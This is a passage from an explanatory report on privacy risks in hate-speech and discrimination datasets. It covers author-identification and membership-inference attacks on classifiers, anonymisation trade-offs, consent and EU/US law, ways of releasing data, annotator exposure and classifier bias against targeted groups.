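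The Twitter increase may not come from personal style. The three most prolific authors wrote all but 197 of the 6,792 tweets, so they wrote at least 1,842 (90%) of the 2,039 hateful ones. In such data, knowing that a tweet is hateful narrows down who wrote it, so any good hate detector would help the probe.

The probe also works on posts that someone feeds into the model. It requires those posts and others whose authors are known, and anyone who has both could compare the texts directly. The result is a good reason not to publish the lists of numbers as a safe replacement for the posts, but it is not evidence that the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, record who wrote the training data. To test that, the team would have needed to compare authors in the training data with similar authors who were not in it.

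*Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* adds three other measures of exposure:

- **Confidence by author.** The author's identity accounts for 22% of the variation in the classifier's confidence on Reddit and 61% on Twitter. Some of this is legitimate, because a perfect classifier would also give higher scores to people who post more hate.
- **Uneven errors.** The false positive rate differs between authors, with a standard deviation of 0.11 for the 25 Reddit authors. Each of them had only about six harmless comments in the test. If all 25 had the same underlying error rate, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.11.
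- **A direct attack.** A separate BERT model, trained on the original posts to name their authors, was right 19.0% of the time for the 25 Reddit authors and 87.2% of the time on Twitter.

### Scoring privacy against detection

The team combined the four measures with detection performance in a single score, adapted from *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*. Let Ho be the classifier's performance on the original posts, Hp its performance after anonymisation, and Hmaj the performance of always giving the most common label. The share of useful detection that survives is:

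Relative detection = (Hp − Hmaj) ÷ (Ho − Hmaj)

For each of the four measures, the team divides the value after anonymisation by the value before. The mean of the four ratios is the relative exposure, and the score is relative detection minus relative exposure.

Suppose that always answering "harmless" is right 70% of the time, and that a classifier is right 90% of the time before anonymisation and 85% after. Suppose also that the four ratios are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3.

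Relative detection = (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.75

Relative exposure = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.3) ÷ 4 = 0.55

Score = 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20

Unchanged posts score 0, because both parts equal 1. A positive score means exposure fell by a larger share than detection did.

The team compared AgnoSpeech with seven other tools. These are the results for one tool of each kind, with the thorough version of AgnoSpeech:

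| Treatment | Reddit (25): posts labelled correctly | Reddit (25): authors named by probe | Twitter: posts labelled correctly | Twitter: authors named by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 39.8% | 91.0% | 88.2% |
| Deleting names (Presidio) | 90.0% | 40.5% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Language-model anonymiser (RUPTA) | 80.7% | 32.8% | 87.3% | 83.7% |
| Strong word noise (SanText) | 69.7% | 8.7% | 69.7% | 46.6% |
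| AgnoSpeech, all three steps | 89.3% | 22.7% | 85.6% | 75.1% |

Deleting names reduced detection only slightly and barely affected the probe. Strong noise reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, but it also lowered detection by about 20 points. About 70% of the tweets are harmless, so a classifier that never flags anything would be right about 70% of the time, and the classifier for noisy tweets did no better.

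AgnoSpeech falls in between. On Reddit it nearly halved the probe's success without reducing detection performance. On Twitter, detection performance fell by about five points, and the probe still identified the correct author for three in four tweets. Skipping the restoring step lowered the probe's success on Reddit further, to 16.9%, but made the text much harder to read.

### How much the scores can bear

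AgnoSpeech has the best published average score across the three sets of authors, at 0.50, compared with 0.41 to 0.45 for the name-masking tools. These scores have two problems.

The published Reddit scores match the formula only if Hmaj is about 16%, a figure that the paper lists next to the results of its direct attack. But Hmaj should be about 68%, because about that share of the 25 authors' comments are harmless and a classifier that always answered "harmless" would be right that often. Using 16% makes a useless classifier appear to have kept most of its ability. With 68% in the formula, the score for strong noise falls from 0.40 to about −0.3, and the score for the language-model anonymiser falls from 0.43 to about 0.1. AgnoSpeech stays at about 0.6, still the highest of the three.

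The other problem is that two of the four measures fall sharply under almost any treatment. After the program deleted names from the tweets, the direct attack's success rate fell from 87.2% to 10.7%, and the spread in false positive rates fell from 0.21 to 0.01. Yet the probe, which is trained on the altered posts, still identified 82.6% of authors. The direct attack used a model trained on the original tweets and not retrained on the altered ones. The Yelp experiment suggests that retraining would restore much of its accuracy. If the Reddit score uses only the other two measures, along with the corrected Hmaj, the score for deleting names drops from about 0.5 to 0.1 and AgnoSpeech's from 0.6 to 0.3. AgnoSpeech still scores higher, but a name-masking tool no longer seems to offer much protection.

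The study's data is also limited to at most 50 authors on one site and ten on the other, from datasets published in 2019 and 2016. So few authors, all of them prolific, make the attacker's task easier than usual, although the team points out that anyone with the raw data could pick out its most frequent posters.

The Reddit labels also favour AgnoSpeech. According to the paper, only comments that matched a keyword search received the label "hateful". A method that keeps the words most useful for predicting that label will keep the keywords, and a classifier needs little else. AgnoSpeech might reduce detection more on data where people had labelled sarcasm or veiled insults.

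Finally, the team altered the test posts as well as the training posts. A platform using such a classifier would receive unaltered posts and have to decide whether to run AgnoSpeech on each one first. That is feasible because it takes a few milliseconds per post, but the study doesn't report how the classifier performs on unaltered posts.

### Working out which posts a classifier was trained on

Researchers sometimes publish a classifier but keep the posts it was trained on private. An attacker may still be able to use membership inference to test whether a particular text was in the training data. Models tend to assign higher confidence to examples they were trained on, so unusually high confidence can suggest that the text was included.

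A classifier may give only a faint clue about which texts it was trained on. In *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, Novak and Abusaqer (2026) tried a simple attack on a small language model that they had trained to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The attack had an AUC of 0.56. AUC is the probability that the attack gives a random training example a higher score than a random example from outside the training data, so guessing would give 0.5. Training for two passes over the data instead of three reduced the leak with almost no loss of accuracy.

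In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) extracted much more information about training data from larger models. They studied classifiers that flag harmful or distressed messages to chatbots. Their attacker submits a text, sees the probability the classifier gives each label, and compares it with the probability from a similar classifier trained on other data. The attacker concentrates on borderline texts, which are the hardest for an independent classifier to label correctly. If the target classifier is confident about such a text, the text was probably in its training data.

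For a classifier that detects users in need of emotional support, the attack identified 19% of the distressed conversations in the training data, with a false positive rate of 5%. That was 3.5 times as many as the best earlier attacks. This is worrying if the attacker already has a short list of suspects, but the attack is less useful for searching widely. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidate conversations were in the training data, it would flag 190 correctly and 4,950 wrongly.

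Two of the team's results are directly relevant to discrimination data. Hate speech was one of the two most exposed kinds of harmful content they compared, with an AUC of up to 0.74. They think subjective categories leak more because a model that cannot learn a clear rule memorises the ambiguous examples. If so, the posts that annotators disagree about are probably the most exposed. The team also trained classifiers to tell posts in a Reddit forum about depression from posts in other health forums, which is closer to a collection of testimonies. The AUC was 0.87 on the borderline posts, compared with 0.61 to 0.65 for an attack that did not single them out.

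Membership inference can reveal that researchers collected a post and how they labelled it, but only to an attacker who already has the text. The attacker learns nothing new from this if the dataset is public. It matters more if, for example, a manager has a screenshot of a deleted complaint and wants to know whether it ended up in a private collection of reports about the company.

Researchers can reduce the leak when they train a model. Some copy rare examples several times so that the classifier sees enough of them, but Hughes and colleagues found that this raised the AUC on borderline examples to as high as 0.96. Adding paraphrases instead of copies lowered it. Removing the exposed examples before training is unlikely to work, because the team found nothing in their content that distinguished them from the rest.

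Another common precaution is LoRA, a way of training that leaves the original model's weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack on a text-generating model detected 83% of the training examples after ordinary training and 1.5% after LoRA. Hughes and colleagues tested classifiers and found that LoRA protected the easy examples, but the borderline ones still leaked.

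Other attacks try to recover the training text itself. In *Text Revealer*, Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar (2022) used GPT-2, an early text generator, to write passages in the style of the private data, and adjusted them according to the classifier's responses. Most classifiers are built on a public language model. In *Deconstructing Classifiers*, Elmahdy and Salem (2023) used that base model to generate likely next words and the label-assigning part of the classifier to rule out those that fit badly. They tested this with sentences they had planted in the training data. Both studies show that text can leak from a classifier, but neither shows how often an ordinary post would. Text from a deleted post could even remain in the classifier's weights after the original is gone.

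### What sharing the weights adds

Researchers can let others use a classifier by running it on their own server and returning the results, or by publishing its weights for anyone to download. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly separates attacks that need only a model's outputs from attacks that use its internal signals.

The owner of a model hosted on a server can limit the number of queries, return a label without a probability, or add noise to the probabilities. Hughes and colleagues found that a little noise lowered their attack's AUC by 2 to 5 points and reduced accuracy by less than one point. Heavier noise lowered one model's AUC from 0.87 to 0.70. The server should give the same noisy answer each time someone submits the same post, or an attacker could ask repeatedly and average out the noise. Returning only labels also helps, though Hughes and colleagues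 cite earlier work that infers membership from labels alone.

None of these controls works once the weights are released. An attacker with a copy can run the classifier without noise as often as they like, and the researcher cannot monitor this or take the copy back. The attacker can also read the internal numbers that the probe used and compare the classifier with the public model it was built on.

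In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used such a comparison to estimate the make-up of the training data. They trained BERT on 5,000 texts with varying proportions of each class, such as sports news and business news. Then they blended the weights of the original and trained models to imitate the stages in between, and measured which class of sample text would have pushed the weights in the direction they had moved. Their estimates of each class's share were off by about five percentage points on average. The method needs labelled samples from the same source as the training data. Applied to a hate-speech classifier, it might reveal what share of the training posts were hateful or which groups they targeted. It might also work if an attacker treated each author as a class and had enough of their writing, but the study didn't try that.

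*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses published weights to pick out texts from a large web collection that resemble the training data. The selected texts were good enough to train a similar model, but they may not be the ones the developers used. An attacker would therefore get a list of candidates, which membership inference could narrow down.

None of these experiments identified the author of a training post from a classifier's weights, and releasing the posts themselves is clearly riskier. But publishing only the weights doesn't keep the posts fully private. The case for keeping the weights on a server is strongest when the training data contains testimonies that their authors have since deleted. However, if other researchers can only send posts to a classifier, they cannot examine its internal workings or adapt it to another language. *Introducing the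 Privacy-HSD Trade-off* published all three of its classifiers trained on unaltered posts.

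## Consent, law and ways of releasing posts

Masking names or rewriting posts lowers the risk to authors, but it doesn't settle whether researchers should have asked the authors in the first place. Many researchers think they don't need to, and their reasoning is short:

1. The author made the post public.
2. Anyone may study what is public.
3. So researchers do not need the author's consent.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion covers only reading and counting posts, which is less than researchers usually want. Releasing a dataset also involves copying the posts, labelling some of them "hateful" and giving the result to strangers, and that needs a further argument.

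### A million Bluesky posts

On 26 November 2024 Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded one million public posts from the social network Bluesky to the company's site for sharing models and datasets. According to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024), he intended them for machine learning research, and each post included its author's account identifier. He removed the posts the next day after a backlash and apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent in data collection". Others defended the dataset, arguing that the posts were already public.

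The defenders were right that the posts were public. Bluesky sends everything that happens on the site to a feed that any program can read. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* reports that other people then uploaded collections of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, some of them apparently to annoy the people who had complained. The creator of the largest told objectors, "If you don't want to be recorded, then don't post it."

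Someone who posts jokes loses little by following that advice, but the tenant in Mill Street would have to keep quiet about the landlord. People who describe discrimination in public usually want others to hear about it, and a rule that they must accept any later use of their words or say nothing would most burden those with something to report.

404 Media also mentions a research team that had used 235 million Bluesky posts earlier that year. The team anonymised the data and told users how to have their posts excluded. Its collection was 235 times the size of van Strien's, so size alone can't explain why his release looks worse. What a researcher removes from the data and whether authors can opt out also matter.

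### What users expect

Most posts are public, but many people who write them do not realise who can use them. Fiesler and Proferes (2018), in *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, surveyed 268 people with public Twitter accounts in July 2016. Of these, 61% had not known that researchers use tweets, and 43% thought researchers were not allowed to use them without permission. Twitter's privacy policy did allow this, and named universities among the organisations that receive public tweets, but few people read such policies.

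Of the respondents, 65% said researchers should not be allowed to use tweets without permission. But only 14% said they would refuse if a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, while 53% would agree and the rest said it would depend. Most people apparently care more about being asked than about keeping their tweets out of research.

Their answers also changed a great deal with the details of the study:

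| How a study uses the person's tweets | Share who would feel uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| One tweet among millions | 21% |
| One tweet, quoted without a username | 26% |
| One tweet among a few dozen | 47% |
| The person's entire Twitter history | 49% |
| One tweet, with the person's profile information | 55% |
| A tweet the person has since deleted | 64% |
| One tweet, without ever telling the person | 67% |

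The respondents were paid online workers, nearly all of them American, and the survey is ten years old. Its questions were also about tweets in general. People may mind a researcher reading their jokes less than reading their account of being refused a flat, so the figures could well understate the discomfort of people who write testimonies. Fiesler and Proferes say that users' attitudes alone can't determine whether research is ethical. Still, the answers show that the word "public" poorly describes what people have agreed to.

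### Whether anyone may study what is public

In *Together in Public*, an essay in How We Get To Next, Fiesler objects that some researchers consider only whether data is public. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, so even public information can end up somewhere it should not. Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2020), in *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy Experiences, Expectations, and Measures*, list five things that describe a flow: who sends the information, whom it is about, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. People may be happy for a fitness tracker to send their heart rate to a doctor but not to an insurer.

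When a researcher copies the Mill Street testimony into a dataset, its recipients and the terms of sharing change. The tenant is still the sender, and the post still concerns the tenant and the landlord and reveals an accent and a workplace. But its recipients used to be other users of the site, who saw it in a conversation, and now include anyone who downloads the dataset. On the site, the tenant could answer replies, correct a mistake or delete the post, but can't do any of this in the dataset.

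Minaei and colleagues asked 191 people in Europe and the United States how acceptable it would be for various recipients to notice that the participants had deleted a post. The participants worried significantly more about companies and governments than about friends, relatives or colleagues. The survey did not cover universities, which people may trust more. It also measured worry, but the greater danger to someone who writes a testimony often comes from a person they know.

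One weakness of contextual integrity as a guide to research on hate is that it starts from the norms people already hold, some of which deserve to be broken. Members of a forum devoted to insulting a minority may expect only sympathisers to read it, but researchers seem to have little reason to respect that expectation. A new flow of information can be justified if it does enough good. The theory is mainly useful because researchers who apply it have to state what has changed and for whom.

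### Asking thousands of people

The most practical objection to requiring consent is that nobody could obtain it. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues, 2026) presents 527 million Reddit posts from 2007 to 2023 that discuss race, sexuality, age, disability, body weight or skin tone. No team could contact everyone who wrote these posts, and many of those people have presumably abandoned their accounts.

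Requiring consent would also distort the results. Suppose 1,000 people each wrote one post, 50 of the posts are hateful, and a researcher asks everyone for permission to use their post. If 10% of the hateful authors agree and 50% of the others do, the researcher may use 5 hateful posts and 475 harmless ones. Hate then makes up about 1% of the data instead of 5%. A consent rule would in effect let people who post hate decide whether anyone can measure it, even though the groups they target have a strong interest in having it measured.

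Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Ethical Risks of Analyzing Crisis Events on Social Media*, argue instead that researchers still need unambiguous consent when personal information is available online. They argue that people who post during a disaster are at their most vulnerable, so collecting their posts without dedicated consent and careful thought severely violates their privacy. Testimonies of discrimination are more like these posts than like ordinary tweets. But if researchers applied this standard to every post, they could hardly study hate.

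Asking people for consent is more practical when a dataset is small. Gunturi and colleagues found 1,312 comments in which people answered stereotypes with stories, and a team could write to that many people. But a message from a stranger about a racist incident years ago may upset the recipient, and a researcher who writes to people who post hate may become their next target. Fiesler and Proferes suggest lighter measures, such as telling people afterwards and offering to remove their posts. *Users' Views of Ethics in Social Media Research* (Williams, Burnap and colleagues, 2017) recommends that researchers assess the likely harm to users before publishing their content.

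Researchers have a good case for studying hateful posts without consent, because asking the people who wrote them is difficult and the findings are in the public interest. These reasons give less support for releasing the posts. If other researchers can check the work using masked text or by applying for access, the public interest does not justify publishing usernames on an open website.

### Do authors of hate have a weaker claim?

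If consent exists to protect people from being used for others' purposes, a tenant who posts about facing discrimination arguably has a much stronger claim to it than someone who posts "never rent to northerners". Someone who publicly attacks a group has involved other people without asking them, and can hardly complain when those people, or researchers acting in their interest, examine the attack. People who post testimonies have attacked nobody and have often already been harmed.

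Another objection to the view that hateful authors forfeit their privacy is that the right to privacy does not depend on good behaviour. Applying such a rule would also require someone to decide who is hateful. Definitions vary between datasets and countries, and a government could put its critics in that category. The rule is also difficult to apply in practice because researchers collect posts before they label them, so when they would need to ask for consent, they don't yet know which authors to ask.

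The first answer seems right about studying posts, and the second about exposing the people who wrote them. Researchers do not need a person's permission to count their insults, but they should hide that person's identity as carefully as anyone else's, since a post labelled as hate may have been mislabelled. A team that has deliberately picked out testimonies cannot claim that it was unable to tell them apart from hate.

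### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's highest court considered when coded text counts as personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had invited a bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on a decision about compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU bodies, found that the board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

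The press release on the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), contains three points that matter for discrimination data:

- A personal opinion is information about the person who expresses it, whatever its content or effects.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. It may fall outside the definition for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned.
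- The duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them at that time. Replacing names with codes later does not cancel it.

The case arose under the rules for EU bodies, but the Court considers the definition essentially identical to the GDPR's, as Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) points out. Readers disagree about the ruling. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, maintains in *When data relate to us* that pseudonymised data is still personal data because re-identification is possible. As a general statement, this goes further than the Court, which expressly rejected the view that such data is always personal.

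The disagreement probably makes little difference for social-media posts. The test, as quoted in the judgment's text on the legal database Lexploria, is whether anyone could identify the person by "all the means reasonably likely to be used". In an earlier case, *Breyer* (2016), the Court excluded means that the law prohibits or that would take disproportionate time, cost and effort. Pasting a sentence into a search engine takes seconds, and the language-model agents described earlier cost a few dollars per person. A dataset with searchable text or post IDs is therefore likely to be personal data for almost anyone who holds it.

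In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR, so that information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person. This proposal is separate from the EU's amendment of its AI Act. Unless the proposal becomes law, the Court's interpretation of the existing definition still applies.

The GDPR also restricts the use of data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, all of which are common in discrimination data. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". It would cover a man's own public post saying that a hotel turned him away for being gay, but not a neighbour's post about it. Even when the exception applies, a researcher still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data, such as a task in the public interest, or a legitimate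 interest that the interests of the post's author do not override. Neil Brown, an internet lawyer whom 404 Media asked about the Bluesky datasets, said that some people think public data is "fair game" but that in his opinion the GDPR "simply does not work that way".

The GDPR does not always require consent either, because EU or national law can allow research on sensitive data without it. Researchers do not have to notify each author if that would take disproportionate effort, and they may refuse to erase a post if erasing it would seriously impair the research. They must still protect the data, for instance by collecting no more than they need and using pseudonyms where the research permits. These exemptions suit a team that analyses posts on its own server, but they are harder to apply to a public release, because people who download the file may not be doing research.

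### What American rules exempt

US rules for federally funded research protect "human subjects", meaning people a researcher interacts with or obtains identifiable private information about. Private information is, roughly, what a person can reasonably expect nobody to record or make public, so public posts usually fall outside the definition. A separate exemption covers the reuse of identifiable information that is publicly available. Fiesler and Proferes note that many university ethics boards therefore consider public data outside their responsibility.

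The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's board decided in June 2025 that the ISAAC project was not human-subjects research. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, its reasons were that the project used existing public data without contacting anyone, and that the team removed user-level identifiers before any analysis. The first reason may be enough under the regulation. The second is weaker than it sounds, because the released corpus keeps each post's ID, and the team acknowledges that someone could use the IDs to recover usernames from Reddit archives.

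Gunturi and colleagues also concluded that their study did not need review, reasoning that Reddit users have no expectation of privacy. They still call their data "public but sensitive" and withhold most of it. Their example is worth following, because deciding that a rule does not apply does not reduce the risk to the people who wrote the posts.

### Five ways of releasing posts

Researchers can share discrimination data in several ways, which differ in what they expose, whether an author can still withdraw a post, and whether other researchers can repeat the results.

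| What the researcher releases | What it exposes | Does deleting the original post have any effect? | Can others repeat the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post IDs and labels only | The account behind every post that is still online | Yes, for anyone who fetches the posts later | Less well every year |
| Masked full text, without IDs | Whatever the masking missed, and the account if a text search finds the post | No | Yes, on the masked text |
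| Full text after an application | As much as the file contains, but to fewer people | Only if the researcher tells the recipients | Yes, if the researcher approves them |
| Full text after accepting a data use agreement | As much as the file contains, to anyone who accepts the terms | Only if recipients replace their copies | Yes |
| No posts, only methods and totals | Very little | Yes, as there is no copy to delete | They can repeat the method on other posts |

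Researchers often combine these ways of releasing posts. They can ask people to apply for access and also mask the text, or require applicants to sign a data use agreement.

For *HateMirage*, Kasu, Biradar and colleagues (2026) assembled 4,530 comments that spread hate through false claims, such as that a religious group deliberately spread Covid-19. When collecting comments, they did not record usernames, profile links or timestamps, and they masked names where they thought it appropriate. They also had a language model translate comments written in a mix of Hindi and English into English, because most language models work better in English. Translation also makes the original comments harder to find, since a search for the translated sentence is unlikely to return them. Comments already in English keep their wording and punctuation, so a search may still find those.

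Masking names in this kind of data can remove information that researchers need. The examples in the HateMirage paper replace the accused group with "[Religious Group]", so a reader can see how the accusation works but not whom it targets. Researchers need to know the target to compare false claims about different groups. Masking private individuals but keeping the names of groups would serve that research better, although it would also leave the accusation intact for anyone who wants to repeat it. Kasu and colleagues add a data use agreement and forbid recipients to redistribute the comments.

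**Applications.** Gunturi and colleagues publish their code, their list of racial terms and their labelling instructions, but not the text of the posts, user identifiers, or the pairs of stereotypes and replies. Researchers can request the annotated dataset, and the team considers the purpose of each request and how the applicant would protect the stories. This suits testimonies, because a few people have good reason to read them closely and they could hurt the people who wrote them if misused. However, access depends on the team continuing to answer requests, and the team has power over who may check its work.

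Zaghouani and colleagues also require researchers to apply for access to ArabDiscrim, describing their aims and ethical safeguards. The licence is restrictive and excludes commercial use. Approved applicants receive much more revealing data than Gunturi and colleagues released publicly: the posts, their Facebook IDs, and the name, ID and main country of the page behind each one. The team keeps the page details so that others can reproduce the results and study how different kinds of page spread discrimination.

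That is a good reason to name a newspaper or a politician, who speak to the public as part of their job, but a poor one to name a blogger. ArabDiscrim already records each page's category, including news media (29%), politicians (18%), community pages (15%) and bloggers (12%). The team could have kept the names of news media and politicians and given the other pages random codes. Researchers could still have compared bloggers with newspapers and followed each page over time. The team would also have had to remove the post IDs, because they lead back to the page.

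**Data use agreements.** Anyone can access ISAAC by registering with an email address and accepting an agreement that limits use to non-commercial academic research. The agreement forbids users from re-identifying anyone, combining the corpus with Reddit archives to do so, training generative AI on it or using it for surveillance. Users must scroll through the whole text before accepting, and the website records which version they accepted and when.

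Such an agreement has to protect a lot of personal information in the corpus. Each author has one random code across all posts and all six topics, which links a person's comments on race, disability and sexuality over 17 years. Hemmatian and colleagues also trained a model to guess where each author lives, down to the US state, from their word choice, the forums they use and the times they post. An attacker could use the guessed location as an indirect identifier, even if the author never disclosed it. Gunturi and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately recorded only what people said about themselves.

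Hemmatian and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not claim that re-identification is technically prevented". They keep the post IDs so that researchers can reconstruct conversations, check where data came from and link it to other Reddit collections. Reconstructing conversations does not require the real IDs. The team could give every post a random number and record the number of the post it answers, which would preserve the conversations while removing the direct route to the username. Researchers would lose the link to other collections, but the team could provide it only to those who apply for it.

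An agreement deters researchers who have a job and a reputation to lose. It does little to deter someone who registers with a throwaway address, and nobody would notice if that person matched posts to accounts on their own laptop. If they published the result, the agreement would give the university grounds to act. A click-through agreement can serve thousands of people without the human judgement about each recipient that an application involves. That is reasonable for text that would do little harm if someone broke the terms, but ISAAC contains full text, lasting codes, locations and post IDs, and the agreement is the main safeguard against someone using them to find a username.

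A team can withhold all posts and publish only its word lists, labelling instructions, code and totals. Other researchers can then try the method on new posts, but they cannot check whether the team labelled the original ones sensibly. As a compromise, the team can let them run calculations on the original posts through a server that returns only totals. ISAAC's website already has a page for running queries without downloading the corpus, though it also offers downloads. If queries were the only form of access, the server would also have to withhold totals based on very few people, since a count of posts by one author in one small forum may reveal who the author is.

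### Deletion and shrinking datasets

Releasing only post IDs has long seemed a fair compromise, because anyone who fetches the dataset later will not get posts that users have since deleted. However, these deletions shrink the dataset. *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* reports a 2026 attempt to fetch a well-known collection of about 16,000 tweets, published in 2016 and labelled as racist, sexist or neither. The attempt recovered 9,523 tweets, or about 60%, which at a steady rate is a loss of about 5% a year.

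The missing tweets are unlikely to be a random sample, because platforms remove hateful posts and suspend the people who write them. Suppose 5,000 of the 16,000 tweets were hateful, and half of those and 36% of the rest have disappeared. Of the 9,540 that remain, 2,500 are hateful, so the hateful share has fallen from 31% to 26%. Two teams that fetch the dataset in different years will train and test their classifiers on different posts, so they cannot tell whether a better score comes from a better classifier or from the difference in posts.

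IDs are also useless without a way to fetch the posts. Zaghouani and colleagues collected ArabDiscrim through CrowdTangle, which Facebook's owner discontinued in August 2024, a month after the last posts in the corpus. A release containing only IDs would therefore have been very difficult to use from the start.

A source's licence can determine how data is released, regardless of the risk. The team that fetched the 9,523 tweets is releasing its Twitter data as tweet IDs, without text or user IDs, because the source's terms require it. It is releasing its Reddit data as text because the original licence allows that, although its study found risks to authors on both sites.

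In a survey by Minaei and colleagues, 82% of participants had deleted a post, and they estimated that about 35% of their deletions came more than a week after posting. Their main reason was that the post had become irrelevant, but 51% agreed that when someone deletes a post, its content is sensitive, damaging or embarrassing to that person. This makes a list of dead IDs risky in itself, because someone who kept an old copy of the full text can use the list to pick out the posts that are no longer online. Some services have collected deleted posts on purpose.

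A failed fetch also doesn't show why a post is gone. The author may have regretted and deleted it, or a moderator may have removed it against the author's wishes. Respect for the author's choice is a reason to drop posts that authors deleted, but researchers need the posts that moderators removed to study whether platforms remove the right ones.

A dataset released with full text still contains posts that are later deleted from the platform. Kraft and Usbeck point out that under the GDPR people can withdraw their consent, but that withdrawal is hardly feasible once others have copied a collection, trained models on it and quoted it in papers. Researchers can still limit the damage by keeping the post IDs to themselves, checking once a year which posts are still online and publishing a new version without the rest. A data use agreement can oblige recipients to replace their copies. The team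 could keep a locked copy of the old version for anyone who needs to verify a published result. This extra work seems clearly worthwhile for testimonies. If a moderator removed a post as hateful, the locked copy may be the only evidence left, which is a reason to keep it but not to publish it.

### Identifying the annotators

A release can expose the people who labelled the posts as well as those who wrote them. Researchers who study disagreement between annotators need each annotator's labels separately, often with the annotator's age, sex, nationality or religion. Such a file shows what each annotator thinks about hundreds of posts on race, religion and politics. Under the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, those judgements are probably personal data if someone can work out whose they are.

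A few details can single out an annotator. Suppose a dataset has 60 annotators and lists their sex (two values), age band (four), religion (four) and nationality (five). That makes 2 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 160 possible combinations. If all combinations were equally common, about 69% of the annotators would have one that nobody else in the dataset shared. Real groups are less evenly spread, so fewer annotators would be unique, but those who are will tend to come from minorities.

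Members of small teams are even easier to identify. Kasu and colleagues describe the two people who checked HateMirage's explanations as a doctoral scholar specialising in hate speech and a graduate student. This is useful information about their expertise, but people who know them could probably guess who they are. If a paper thanks its annotators by name and the dataset lists one woman from Morocco, a reader can easily work out which name is hers.

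The consequences for annotators depend on where they live. Someone who marked an attack on a religious minority as hateful, or declined to, may face trouble from relatives, an employer or the state. People whose posts were labelled hateful may also look for somebody to blame.

Researchers have less excuse for surprising annotators than for surprising authors, because they know who the annotators are and can ask them. Before the work starts, they can explain which details they plan to release and let annotators decline to have some of them published. They can also merge categories until several annotators share every combination, or publish separate tables for age, religion and nationality, with different annotator codes in each so that nobody can join them. Merging removes some detail about which groups disagree with each other. The Arabic sexism dataset described earlier has three annotators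 per dialect, so merging categories within a dialect won't hide anyone from their colleagues. In such cases, individual labels are better shared only with researchers who apply for access.

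## How deployed classifiers err on targeted groups

A classifier trained on discrimination data may end up moderating posts by millions of people who took no part in the research. It often fails the groups it is supposed to protect, by removing their members' posts about discrimination and leaving up posts that attack them. Both kinds of mistake can start in the training data.

### How training produces the errors

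Hate speech is rare, so researchers usually find it by searching for slurs and the names of groups. In the posts they collect, a group's name appears mostly in insults, so a classifier trained on them can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Moderation* that 85% of the sentences in HateXplain containing a neutral word for a marginalised group were labelled "hate speech". A classifier that flagged every such sentence would be right 85% of the time on this dataset but usually wrong on a real platform, where people also use these words to describe themselves or share the news.

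*Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) points out that models trained mainly on examples from outside a group may miss how its own members use a slur.

Annotators add errors when they misread a dialect. The best-known early study of this, by Sap and colleagues (2019), is summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). It found that features of African American English were associated with toxic labels in widely used hate-speech datasets, and that models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in. Another 2019 study found the same bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

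In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would probably make both errors, wrongly flagging what Black people write and missing abuse aimed at them.

Annotators and classifiers also tend to see a post without the conversation around it. *HateDay* found replies, such as "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", that might be hateful but gave too little context to tell. With slurs, the missing context is often who is speaking. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women to judge posts containing a slur against their own group. Their agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, where 0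 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews suggested that personal history explained some of the disagreement, so more context would not remove all of it.

A platform could try to supply the missing context by guessing who the author is. To help detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish, *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) used a language model to estimate from users' tweets and profiles how likely they were to be LGBTQ+. The method did statistically no better than an ordinary classifier. Even if it worked, a platform using it would have to make these guesses about its users, and a leak of them could hurt people far more than a wrongly deleted post.

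### How classifiers perform on an ordinary day of tweets

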